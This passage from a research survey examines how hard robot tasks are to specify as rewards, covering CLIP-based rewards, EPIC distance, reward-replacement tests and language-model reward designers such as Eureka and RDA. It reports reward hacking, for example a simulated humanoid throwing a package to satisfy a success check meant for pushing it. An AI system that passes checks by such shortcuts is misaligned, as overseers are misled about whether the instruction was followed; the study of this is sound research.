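Here dₜ is the angle between the cube's current orientation and the target at step t. The reward also includes a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Suppose the cube starts 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, from the target. Turning it toward the target earns reward, and turning it away by the same angle loses the same amount. When the cube reaches the target, the progress rewards add up to 1.57, whatever route it took. An engineer could write this function in a few minutes, and people are unlikely to disagree about what counts as reaching the target.

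Training the hand to do it was much harder. In a basic simulator, the policy needed about three years of simulated practice. To prepare it for a physical hand, the researchers randomly varied friction, weight and other properties, which raised the figure to about 100 years. The physical hand then managed a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with 50 in simulation, the most the test allowed. Locking one wrist joint raised the median on the physical hand to 28.5. Each policy had only ten attempts and the results varied widely, so that difference is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because the hand had most often dropped the cube while tilting its wrist down. The extra joint probably made control harder, but it did not change the reward function.

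Suppose someone tells a seven-joint arm with a simple gripper to clear a table that holds a crisp packet, half a cup of coffee, a scrap of paper with a phone number on it, and a laptop. A first attempt at a reward might subtract a point for every object still on the table, but the arm could then get a perfect score by sweeping everything onto the floor. Rewarding it for putting objects in the bin would fix that, but the arm would bin the laptop too.

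So whoever writes the reward has to decide what counts as rubbish and what the arm may move. An empty crisp packet is probably rubbish. The scrap of paper looks like rubbish but may be the only thing on the table that can't be replaced, and whether the coffee is rubbish depends on whether its owner is coming back. It might be fine for the arm to lift the laptop to get at a wrapper underneath, but not to close it in the middle of someone's work.

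Damage is also hard to specify in a reward. A limit on force would catch a crushed cup, but spilled coffee can ruin a laptop without any hard contact. Even a complete list of harms would need weights, because if the penalty for a scratch is too large, the best policy may be to leave the table alone.

None of these decisions depends on how many joints the arm has, and better control wouldn't settle any of them. With the wrong reward, a more skilful arm would throw away the laptop more reliably. If the two robots swapped tasks, an engineer could use the same angle formula for the arm turning a cube, and the Shadow Hand clearing the table would still need a rule about scraps of paper. Some benchmarks already use the same reward for different robots. The eight tasks in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) cover both the Fetch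 arm and the Shadow Hand, and all of them give a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise.

Clearing a table is hard to specify only if the benchmark leaves these decisions open. A designer could replace the objects with five red blocks, define red blocks as rubbish, and check whether they end up in a bin. The reward would then fit on one line, even though the arm would have the same number of joints.

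### Teaching a humanoid with one sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tried a reward method on a robot with many joints and goals that are awkward to write as formulas. In experiments first released in 2023, they trained the MuJoCo humanoid to take up poses, using CLIP as the source of reward. CLIP is a vision-language model that learned from images and their captions. It converts a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and a picture and a sentence that match should get similar lists. The reward at each step was the similarity between the two:

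reward = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

I is the list for the current picture of the robot, and T is the list for a sentence describing the pose. One sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling", and another described a robot "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits". The researchers used the first sentence they thought of for each pose.

One of them then watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

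The humanoid had the same 17 motors in all eight tasks, so joint count can't explain the difference in results. The paper's summary attributes the failures to known limits of current vision-language models. In the discussion, the researchers suspected that CLIP couldn't distinguish a robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips from one that is just standing, because the poses look so similar. They suspected that standing on one leg failed because the simulated body has round feet, which may make the pose impossible. These explanations are conjectures, though rewording the sentences describing the tasks and adjusting the training didn't help much.

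The researchers compared four sizes of CLIP model on the kneeling task, and the robot learned to kneel only with the largest, which had a success rate of 100% against 0% for the rest. *MVR* (2026) uses the method as a baseline but runs it with the second-largest of these models, to match the size of its own, so its comparison may understate how well the older method can perform.

The appearance of the simulation also affected the results. With the largest model and the simulator's original graphics, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

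The same method at first failed on a far simpler machine, the car in MountainCar, which can only move back and forth and has to get to the top of a hill. With the original graphics, the researchers couldn't train the car at all using CLIP. After they made the hill and the car look more realistic, the car reached the top every time with most settings. Until they changed the graphics, CLIP worked better for training a humanoid with 17 motors than for training this car.

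CLIP rewards have trouble with simple arms as well. *Preference VLM* (2025) calculated the reward throughout an expert's attempt at a task, found that it only partly followed the expert's progress, and concluded that such rewards are often too coarse for manipulation. *MARVL* shows a similar mismatch for an arm that correctly presses a button. A nearly pressed button looks almost the same as a fully pressed one, whereas a kneeling robot looks very different from a standing one. For an image-based reward, how different success looks from failure probably matters more than the number of joints.

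### The best case for joint count

Testing reward methods on robots with more joints may still be worthwhile, because a more capable body has more ways to satisfy the reward without doing what anyone wanted. A hand that can flick, roll and pinch might allow a shortcut that a simple gripper couldn't carry out. A flawed reward could then pass a test on the gripper and fail on the hand.

Some evidence suggests that a robot with more joints makes a harder test. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example through larger models, longer training or finer control over actions. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. Mania and colleagues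 also saw the humanoid hop on one leg, walk backwards and swirl under a reward meant to produce walking.

But Pan and colleagues didn't vary the number of joints, and an agent can become more capable without gaining any. Simple robots exploit rewards too, as the one-legged Hopper does when it stands still. Extra freedom also does no harm if the reward covers everything people care about. The Shadow Hand often pinched the cube with its little finger, whereas people tend to use the index or middle finger. Nobody had specified this grip, but it was acceptable because the only aim was to turn the cube. More joints make the test harder when the reward leaves out something that matters and the extra movement lets the robot exploit the omission.

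A robot with more joints can also be given a wider range of tasks. A humanoid can kneel, cross its arms or do the splits, while there are few tasks for a car on a hill besides reaching the top. This range partly meets Shah's demand for environments with many plausible goals, but only if the benchmark uses it. A humanoid that only has to walk forward is no better in this respect than Hopper.

Kumar and colleagues come closer to linking dexterity with the difficulty of writing rewards. They say suitable cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) for complex dexterous tasks can be extremely hard to specify. Simple cost functions can leave the learning program stuck on a poor solution, and more detailed ones require a lot of insight into the task. This is a real problem for reward designers, but it concerns how to guide the robot to a goal that may be easy to state.

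Better learning algorithms can reduce the problem. With hindsight experience replay, Plappert and colleagues got better results on the hand from a pass-or-fail reward than from one that measured distance to the goal. They suggest that the distance reward pushed the hand to turn an object immediately, when getting a proper grip first might have worked better. But a better learning algorithm would not determine which scraps of paper the arm should keep.

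Joint count also matters because poor control can hide whether a reward is good or bad. The hand failed to master the pen task even with an exact reward. If a reward method had produced that same reward from human feedback, the low score would have looked like a failure of the method. A robot that can barely move also can't exploit a loophole in a bad reward, so the flaw can go unnoticed.

Training a second policy on the true reward, as in the usual protocol, helps separate these cases. If that policy fails too, the task is too hard for the learning algorithm, and a low score is little evidence against the reward method. The humanoid's poses had no true reward to train on, so Rocamonde and colleagues also had a person label pictures of the robot as kneeling or not, and compared CLIP's rewards with the labels. By this measure, called EPIC distance, the rewards improved steadily from the smallest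 model to the largest. The success rates had shown no difference between the three smaller models, which all scored 0%, while the largest scored 100%.

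## How can the difficulty of specifying a task be measured?

Clearing a table seems harder to specify than turning a cube, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the difference. Several quantities could serve as measures, though most also depend on other factors, such as the learning algorithm or the way people give feedback. A formal statement of the problem helps to separate these influences.

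### The reward design problem

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward design problem with five ingredients:

- **Instructions (I):** descriptions of what someone wants, as text or video, for example.
- **Environments (E):** what the robot can observe and do, and how the world responds.
- **Reward functions (R):** the rules a designer can choose from.
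- **A learning algorithm (L):** the procedure that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy.
- **A score function (S):** a rating of how well the policy's behaviour follows the instruction.

For a particular instruction and environment, the designer looks for the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I)

That is, the designer picks a reward, trains a policy on it, and scores the resulting behaviour against the instruction.

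Control complexity affects L(E, R), since even the best reward may produce a clumsy policy, as it did when the Shadow Hand had to turn a pen. Specification complexity affects the search for an R that leads to the behaviour the instruction describes. Measuring specification complexity alone would require a learning algorithm that always found the best policy for any reward. No such algorithm exists for realistic robots, so a measurement that involves training a policy reflects both kinds of complexity.

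The definition takes the score function as given, but the choice of score function can change how hard the task looks. In one of the paper's tasks, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With a reward written by Eureka, the language-model system, the robot learned to throw the package there instead. A score function that checks only where the package ends up would count this as a success, while one that covers the whole instruction would not. For a task like BASALT's scenic waterfall, nobody knows how to write the score function.

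### The shortest program that works

One candidate measure is the length of the shortest reward program that leads to acceptable behaviour. It gives the expected answer in easy cases, since clearing a table would need a much longer program than opening a drawer. The length of any reward function that works is an upper limit on this measure, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter one doesn't exist.

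The length also depends on what the program can refer to. The drawer formula is short because the simulator supplies the handle's position. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that even inserting a peg has a non-trivial reward function if the program receives only pixels, and that people usually have to learn that function from data. By contrast, Rocamonde and colleagues could specify kneeling in one short sentence because CLIP had already learned from captioned pictures what kneeling looks like. The program for clearing a table would also be short if it could use a ready-made "is rubbish" function, but the difficulty would have moved into that function.

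Some of a program's length may have nothing to do with the goal. Meta-World's partial rewards are meant to help an untrained arm learn, and a sparse reward for the same task could be shorter. A fair comparison between tasks would have to write every program in the same vocabulary and leave out terms that only help training.

### Counting conditions on a plate of toast

Another option is to count the separate conditions in the goal. The package instruction has about four. But people rarely list everything they care about in an instruction, so the count may be too low.

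Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the conditions themselves. In one task, a real robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. Annotators watched two complete attempts side by side, typed in criteria for comparing them, and picked the better attempt on each criterion. These criteria, which the researchers call axes, included speed, smoothness, cleanliness, quality of plating and damage to the toast. The annotators compared 295 pairs and made more than 1,400 judgements, using 41 labels. In the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers set the axes in advance.

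The method then works as follows:

1. Fit one reward model to all the judgements. It takes a video and the name of an axis, and returns a score for that axis. The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to each axis separately.
2. Score every recorded attempt on a chosen set of axes.
3. Train a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with the attempt's scores included in its text instructions. The policy learns what fast or careless attempts look like as well as good ones.
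4. When running the robot, ask for high scores on the axes that matter.
5. If there is time for another round, collect new attempts and new judgements, and repeat.

The table shows the real robot's success rate over 20 attempts per method on each task. For the overall-preferences column, annotators said only which attempt was better overall. They made about as many judgements as in the freeform method, except on the shorts task, where matching that number would have cost too much.

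| Task | Preferences by axis | Overall preferences | Imitation, with successful attempts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The average gain over the next best method was 38 percentage points. In the toast task, it was hard to judge which attempt was better overall, because one might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. In the table-setting task, policies trained only on success or failure put things in the right places but often dropped the plates.

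The gain doesn't measure how much information people lose by giving one overall preference, because it also depends on how the policy is trained. In a simulated task with bread and a can, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. Success fell to 18% when Torne and colleagues averaged the axis scores into one number and trained the policy differently. Overall preferences reached 79% on the same task, within the margin of error of the full method. A program could check all five axes in this task, such as whether the robot had dropped the can.

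The toast experiment is better evidence that an ordinary manipulation task can contain several goals, including some that a check on the toast's final position would miss. It also shows that these goals are awkward to count, since the total for toast could be the 41 labels, the six topics into which the researchers sorted them, or the five axes they used to train the policy. A count also gives speed and plating quality equal weight, although speed can be measured with just a clock and plating quality has to be judged.

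The conditions people mention may also change as the robot improves. In the shorts task, early feedback was mostly about whether the robot made each fold at all, and later feedback was more about wrinkles and alignment. *ROSETTA*, which describes a system for turning language preferences into reward code, calls such preferences "unconstrained, diverse, and dynamic".

### How much feedback, and how much disagreement

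If a goal is hard to convey, people should need to give more feedback before a program learns it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning* (2024) points out that one comparison provides at most one bit of information, so fifteen comparisons can tell apart at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible goals. In practice, the number needed also depends on how the program uses the comparisons.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained simulated agents from fixed sets of recordings, using a simulated teacher's comparisons of clips. In a simple maze, 15 comparisons brought a ball-shaped agent close to its performance with the true reward. In a larger maze, the same number gave between 44% and 86% of the performance with the true reward, depending on how the program chose which clips to show. The goal in both mazes was to reach a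 fixed point, which two coordinates would specify exactly. The researchers suspect that comparing routes is a poor way to convey a destination.

They also used more comparisons for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, starting with 50 instead of five. They explained that the robot's observations contain 17 numbers instead of the maze's four, so the reward takes more data to learn. Yet "run forward as fast as possible" is hardly a more complicated goal than "go to this point". To compare the specification complexity of two tasks by the amount of feedback they need, we would at least have to keep the kind of feedback, the observations and the learning method the same.

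Disagreement between judges can reveal goals that an instruction leaves open. If ten people watch a robot throw away the scrap of paper with the phone number and five object, the instruction to clear the table hasn't settled what the robot should do. But people can agree on what counts as success and still be unable to write the goal down, as with Hopper's backflip.

Judges may also disagree because two clips look almost the same, and such disagreement is weak evidence about the goal. Asking each person twice would help identify this noise, as would asking them to compare the clips on separate qualities, such as speed and care. If two judges agree that one attempt was faster and the other more careful, but choose different winners, they disagree about how to weigh speed against care. A reward function for one of them might still be easy to write.

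### How often reasonable rewards go wrong

A more practical measure would be the share of plausible reward functions that lead to unwanted behaviour. Several engineers could each write a reward function from the same instruction, and researchers could train a policy on each and count how many policies violate the instruction. This measure comes closest to what someone deploying a robot would want to know, and Eureka's thrown package would count as a failure.

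The result would depend on who wrote the rewards, since an engineer who has seen a robot throw a package will probably write a more careful reward next time. It would also depend on the training, and Pan and colleagues' results with more capable agents suggest using the strongest training available. The count should leave out policies that failed to learn. The judging has to cover the whole instruction, because otherwise the measured failure rate could be zero.

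### Comparing two reward functions directly

When a benchmark has a known true reward, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to do this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It measures how different two rewards are, not how hard a task is to specify. But researchers could use it to make the feedback measure less dependent on control, by counting how many comparisons a method needs before its reward comes within a set distance of the true one.

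A direct comparison can also find errors that don't show when the policy succeeds. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the program learns the ranking A, C, B. The robot will still go to A, so testing its behaviour won't reveal the error. If something later blocks the way to A, the robot will head for C, the worst outcome.

EPIC distance takes three steps to calculate.

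**Remove differences that cannot change the best policy.** Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long rollout, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. EPIC removes it by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

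Here m(s) is the average reward for moves out of state s, and M is the average over all moves. The full version also averages over actions.

After standardising the two rewards, one can calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of moves. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change ρ.

**Convert the correlation to a distance.** The formula is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

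The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

A simple example is a drawer that is either shut or open, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and equal weight on all four possible moves. The "level" reward gives 1 point whenever a move ends with the drawer open. The "progress" reward gives 4 points for opening the drawer and takes away 4 for closing it. The "bonus" reward also gives 4 points for opening it, but has no penalty for closing it.

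| Move | Level | Progress | Bonus | Level, standardised | Progress, standardised | Bonus, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Shut to open | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Open to shut | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Stays open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

For example, the progress reward averages 2 for moves out of the shut state, −2 for moves out of the open state and 0 overall. Its standardised value for staying shut is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 − 0 = −1.

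The standardised level and progress rewards differ only by a factor of two, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. The correlation between level and bonus is about 0.45, which gives a distance of about 0.53. This difference matters because the best policy for the bonus reward is to open and shut the drawer forever. Without standardisation, progress would have correlated more strongly with bonus (0.82) than with level (0.71).

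### What a low distance leaves open

EPIC distance was useful for predicting how well policies would perform in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall. Using moves from an agent acting at random, Gleave and colleagues found that a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward. A policy trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31.

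The researchers also built a reward designed to get a misleadingly low distance. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Measured on random moves, its distance was only 0.02, lower than that of the reward learned from preferences, but the policy trained on it scored −30. Adding an expert's moves raised the distance to 0.40 because the combined set covered more of the maze. A low distance therefore means little if the chosen moves miss the places where the rewards differ.

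Covering more moves when standardising a reward can mean including physically impossible ones, such as jumping across the maze. A learned reward has no training data for these moves, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the reward's values for them are inaccurate.

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much true reward we lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

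loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward's values, and K is larger when the chosen moves cover the policies' behaviour poorly. With γ = 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 before K and ‖R‖ are included, so the limit is reassuring only when the distance is very small.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's limit on loss depends on the size of the reward's values rather than on the gap between the best and worst totals a policy can earn. If that gap is small, a policy can lose most of what it could have gained even when the EPIC distance is low. They also prove that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. Their own family of measures accounts for how the environment responds to actions. In small random environments, one of these correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with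 0.78 for EPIC.

The distance measure was less precise on Reacher, the simulated arm task. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, when the correct answer was 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward, so the measure still ranked the two correctly, but a benchmark couldn't use such estimates to set an absolute pass mark.

Even when the distance between two rewards is exactly 0, one may be harder to learn from than the other. For example, a robot may learn from a dense reward but not from an equivalent sparse one. All these distances also require a true reward to compare with, which nobody has for clearing a table. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could fit a stand-in for the true reward to a large set of human judgements, though any mistakes in the stand-in would affect the results.

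### Taking the reward away

Hopper, the one-legged robot, shows why a benchmark score may reveal little about a reward. At every step, its reward is roughly:

reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (motor force)²

An attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls, so a Hopper that stands still throughout earns about 1,000 points. As Shah pointed out, it can learn to do this from a constant reward, because the longest attempt then earns the most. A reward method could therefore get the same score without learning anything about hopping.

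The reward-replacement test checks for this problem:

1. Train a policy on the true reward and record its score.
2. Replace the reward with zero, a constant or random numbers, and train again with everything else unchanged.
3. Score the new policies in the same way as the original.
4. Compare the results. If the score hardly falls, success on the benchmark is not evidence of a good reward.

Shin and colleagues ran the test on 17 datasets used for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recordings without acting itself. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, and compared the resulting scores, along with that of a policy acting at random, with the score from the true rewards. They measured the damage by dividing the drop from the true-reward score to the best alternative by the drop to the worst. The table shows five of the datasets.

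| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy | Share of performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality recordings | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality recordings | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| Maze, simple | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
| Maze, larger | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25% |

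On 12 of the 17 datasets, the loss was below 20%, the researchers' threshold for a useful test of reward learning. A program given expert recordings can do well by copying them. The reward mattered more when the recordings were random or showed agents pursuing many different goals, as in the mazes. These scores are averages of three runs.

These results provide little evidence about manipulation. The only manipulation setting was the kitchen, where an arm operates things like a kettle and a microwave. Shin and colleagues describe a significant drop on one kitchen dataset, but the rounded scores barely show one, and the other two kitchen datasets fell below the threshold.

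In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues ran a larger study, training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They tried zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did well, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

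Their explanation starts with a precaution in many offline algorithms. The program can't test unfamiliar actions, so it treats them as if they will turn out badly, which favours behaviour that stays within the recordings for a long time. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the precaution favours staying upright, whatever the reward. The HalfCheetah recordings are all the same length, and there the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

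For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts, ten by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with random disturbances. They tested each trained policy on 50 new goals and repeated this over ten runs. With wrong rewards, the two most cautious algorithms generally matched or beat imitation, and clearly beat it on tasks such as pushing an object and inserting a peg. Drawer Open was an exception, but there the algorithms did worse than imitation even with the true reward.

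Li and colleagues obtained these results after changing Meta-World so that an attempt ended as soon as it succeeded, which showed the program which attempts had worked. In the original version, every attempt lasts 500 steps, and they say such data would generally not have this bias. The results therefore don't show that Meta-World tasks themselves reveal the goal. They also don't carry over directly to the usual preference-learning experiment, in which the arm starts without recordings of success and a reward of zero would not train it to open the drawer.

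Li and colleagues recommend testing offline algorithms with wrong rewards as a matter of course, and propose a number for how much the data gives away:

bias = best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives 90, the bias is 10. If the worst wrong reward gives 20, the bias is 1.25. On the expert datasets for Hopper and the two-legged robot Walker2d, the estimated bias was infinite with one of the algorithms, because even the worst wrong reward did not lower the score.

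A large drop in the reward-replacement test shows that the reward matters, but the goal may still be easy to specify. Performance in the simple maze fell by 87% without the true reward, but 15 comparisons were nearly enough to replace that reward. The same would probably be true of Drawer Open with an untrained arm.

Using the same recordings for conflicting goals makes it harder to succeed without learning what someone wants. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, a cart with a pole hinged to it. They used 1,000 random recordings to train policies to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it anticlockwise, depending on the preferences given. The policies did what was preferred for an average of 111, 128 and 190 out of 200 steps respectively, compared with 23, 71 and 72 in the recordings. A policy that ignored the preferences could not have done well at all three goals, but each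 goal would still be easy to write as a formula.

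## What have simulated manipulation experiments found about reward methods?

Language models can probably write formulas for goals that are easy to express that way. Since 2023, several groups have tested this by having language models write reward functions for simulated robots. In many cases, robots trained on these rewards succeed at least as often as robots trained on rewards written by experts. But success usually means passing the task's built-in check. When researchers also checked whether the robot had followed the whole instruction, the two results sometimes differed greatly.

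### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a system that finds reward functions by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code.
2. Ask it for 16 reward functions.
3. Train a policy on each one, and grade the policy with the task's fitness function, a measure supplied by the people who built the benchmark.
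4. Give GPT-4 the best reward function so far, along with figures showing how the fitness and each part of the reward changed during training. Ask for 16 new versions.
5. Stop after five rounds and keep the best reward function found.

The researchers ran this search five times per task, which allows up to 400 reward functions for each. When GPT-4 received only the fitness values, without the detailed figures in step 4, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

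Eureka was tested on 29 tasks. Nine came with the Isaac Gym simulator and used robots such as walkers, a quadcopter and an arm. In the other 20, a pair of Shadow Hands performed tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other or turning a cup by 180 degrees. According to the paper's summary, Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, they matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, so the summary seems to count ties as wins.

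The training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka's search could use the fitness function after every attempt, and the same function then decided the comparison, which favored Eureka. Human designers also work by trial and error, but the experiment didn't control for how many versions they had tried. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, so a single lucky run can't explain the results.

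For the two-handed tasks, the fitness function was the built-in success check. Eureka therefore started with goals that a program could already recognise, and had to find partial rewards that would lead the robot to them. Ma and colleagues similarly define reward design as finding a substitute for a true reward that may be hard to train on directly. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, especially on harder tasks, and a few that correlated negatively still worked much better than the experts'. Eureka also improved when it started from an expert's reward, even a poor one. The researchers suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

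The most striking result was pen spinning, in which a simulated Shadow Hand turns a pen through a fixed pattern for as many cycles as it can. The task requires impressive control, but its goal is still a list of orientations. No method that Plappert and colleagues tried in 2018 had fully mastered even turning a pen to a target. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy on the spinning pattern with the same reward, and the hand learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained on either stage alone never completed a cycle, so the training sequence was as necessary as the reward.

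Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks don't have one. They also taught a humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the figures in step 4. They then showed 20 unaffiliated people one video of this robot and one of a robot trained on Eureka's original best reward, in random order. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran more steadily but a little slower, so a score based on speed alone would have ranked it lower.

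### Text2Reward and the cabinet door

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 17 manipulation tasks, without Eureka's search. The tasks came from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, a suite that includes opening cabinets and pushing chairs. On 13 of the 17, policies trained with the generated rewards roughly matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards in learning speed and success rate. The generated rewards led to higher success rates on some tasks, including Drawer Open, though GPT-4 may have seen Meta-World's public code during training. A good result on Drawer Open is also unsurprising because the goal is just to get a handle to a target position.

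Xie and colleagues also describe a problem that a success rate could easily miss. A robot told to open a cabinet can pull either the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. They address this by showing the user a video after training and letting them add a comment such as "use the door handles". They demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot that was told to lie down and did so the wrong way up. After one comment, GPT-4 wrote a new reward and the robot learned to lie the right way up.

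### Scoring the instruction separately

A comment from a user can correct a fault after someone notices it. Reward Design Agent (RDA), the 2026 system by Lee and colleagues, tries to find such faults automatically by adding images of the robot to a search like Eureka's:

1. GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks, such as grasping a charger and then lifting it off the table.
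2. It writes several reward functions, each made up of parts that correspond to the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward function and records three attempts by each policy.
4. GPT-5 receives images from each attempt along with the reward values. It marks every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and describes what went wrong.
5. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average mark. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if necessary and writes new versions of the reward.
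6. After five rounds, the system returns the best reward function it has found.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, such as stacking cubes or plugging in a charger, and on four tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with expert-written rewards and with their own version of Eureka, which used GPT-5 and the same amount of training but received only numbers.

Each policy received a success rate, based on the benchmark's built-in check, and an alignment rate. The alignment rate measures how fully the robot followed the instruction, including how it was supposed to do the task. For this rate, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three training runs per task, that comes to 60 ratings.

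The researchers then converted the average to a number between 0 and 1. According to the appendix, they divided it by 5, but the lowest possible score would then be 0.2, and some reported scores are 0, so they probably mapped a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 1.

| Source of reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
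| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Experts, dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success check used as reward | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Lee and colleagues report two sets of figures for the experts' dense rewards on the humanoid tasks. The text gives success as 0.08 and alignment as 0.25, but the bar chart shows 0.05 and 0.16. The table uses the chart's figures because they match the averages of the per-task results in the appendix.

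RDA and Eureka scored about the same on the tabletop tasks, with two notable exceptions. The clearest difference in success was on plugging in the charger, where RDA succeeded 67% of the time and no other method ever did. When the arm had to stand a peg upright, policies trained with Eureka passed the check every time but had an alignment rate of only 0.46, compared with 1.00 for RDA and 0.96 for the experts' dense reward. Success and alignment can therefore differ even on a short task for a simple arm.

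On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded more often than RDA but followed the instructions less well:

| Humanoid task | RDA success | RDA alignment | Eureka success | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Delivering a package | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Opening a door and leaving | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

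### How to deliver a package without pushing it

In the package task, the humanoid is supposed to walk steadily to a box, place both hands firmly on the back of it, and push it smoothly to a target about two metres away without losing its balance. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the box instead. According to the simulator code in the appendix, the box is 80 centimetres wide but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, so a robot can throw it fairly easily.

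The built-in check tests only whether the centre of the box comes within 10 centimetres of the target, measured horizontally. It ignores the box's height and speed and the robot's hands and posture. An attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, so the printed code would count a box as delivered while it was still flying over the target.

Eureka's robot passed the check 95% of the time by throwing the box, but its alignment rate was 0.29. RDA's first attempts had a similar problem. The robot leaned its upper body against the box and shoved it along, using its hands only lightly. RDA's success rate reached 1.00 within the first two rounds, so anyone looking only at that rate would have stopped the search there, even though the alignment rate was still about 0.30, or roughly 2.2 on the five-point scale.

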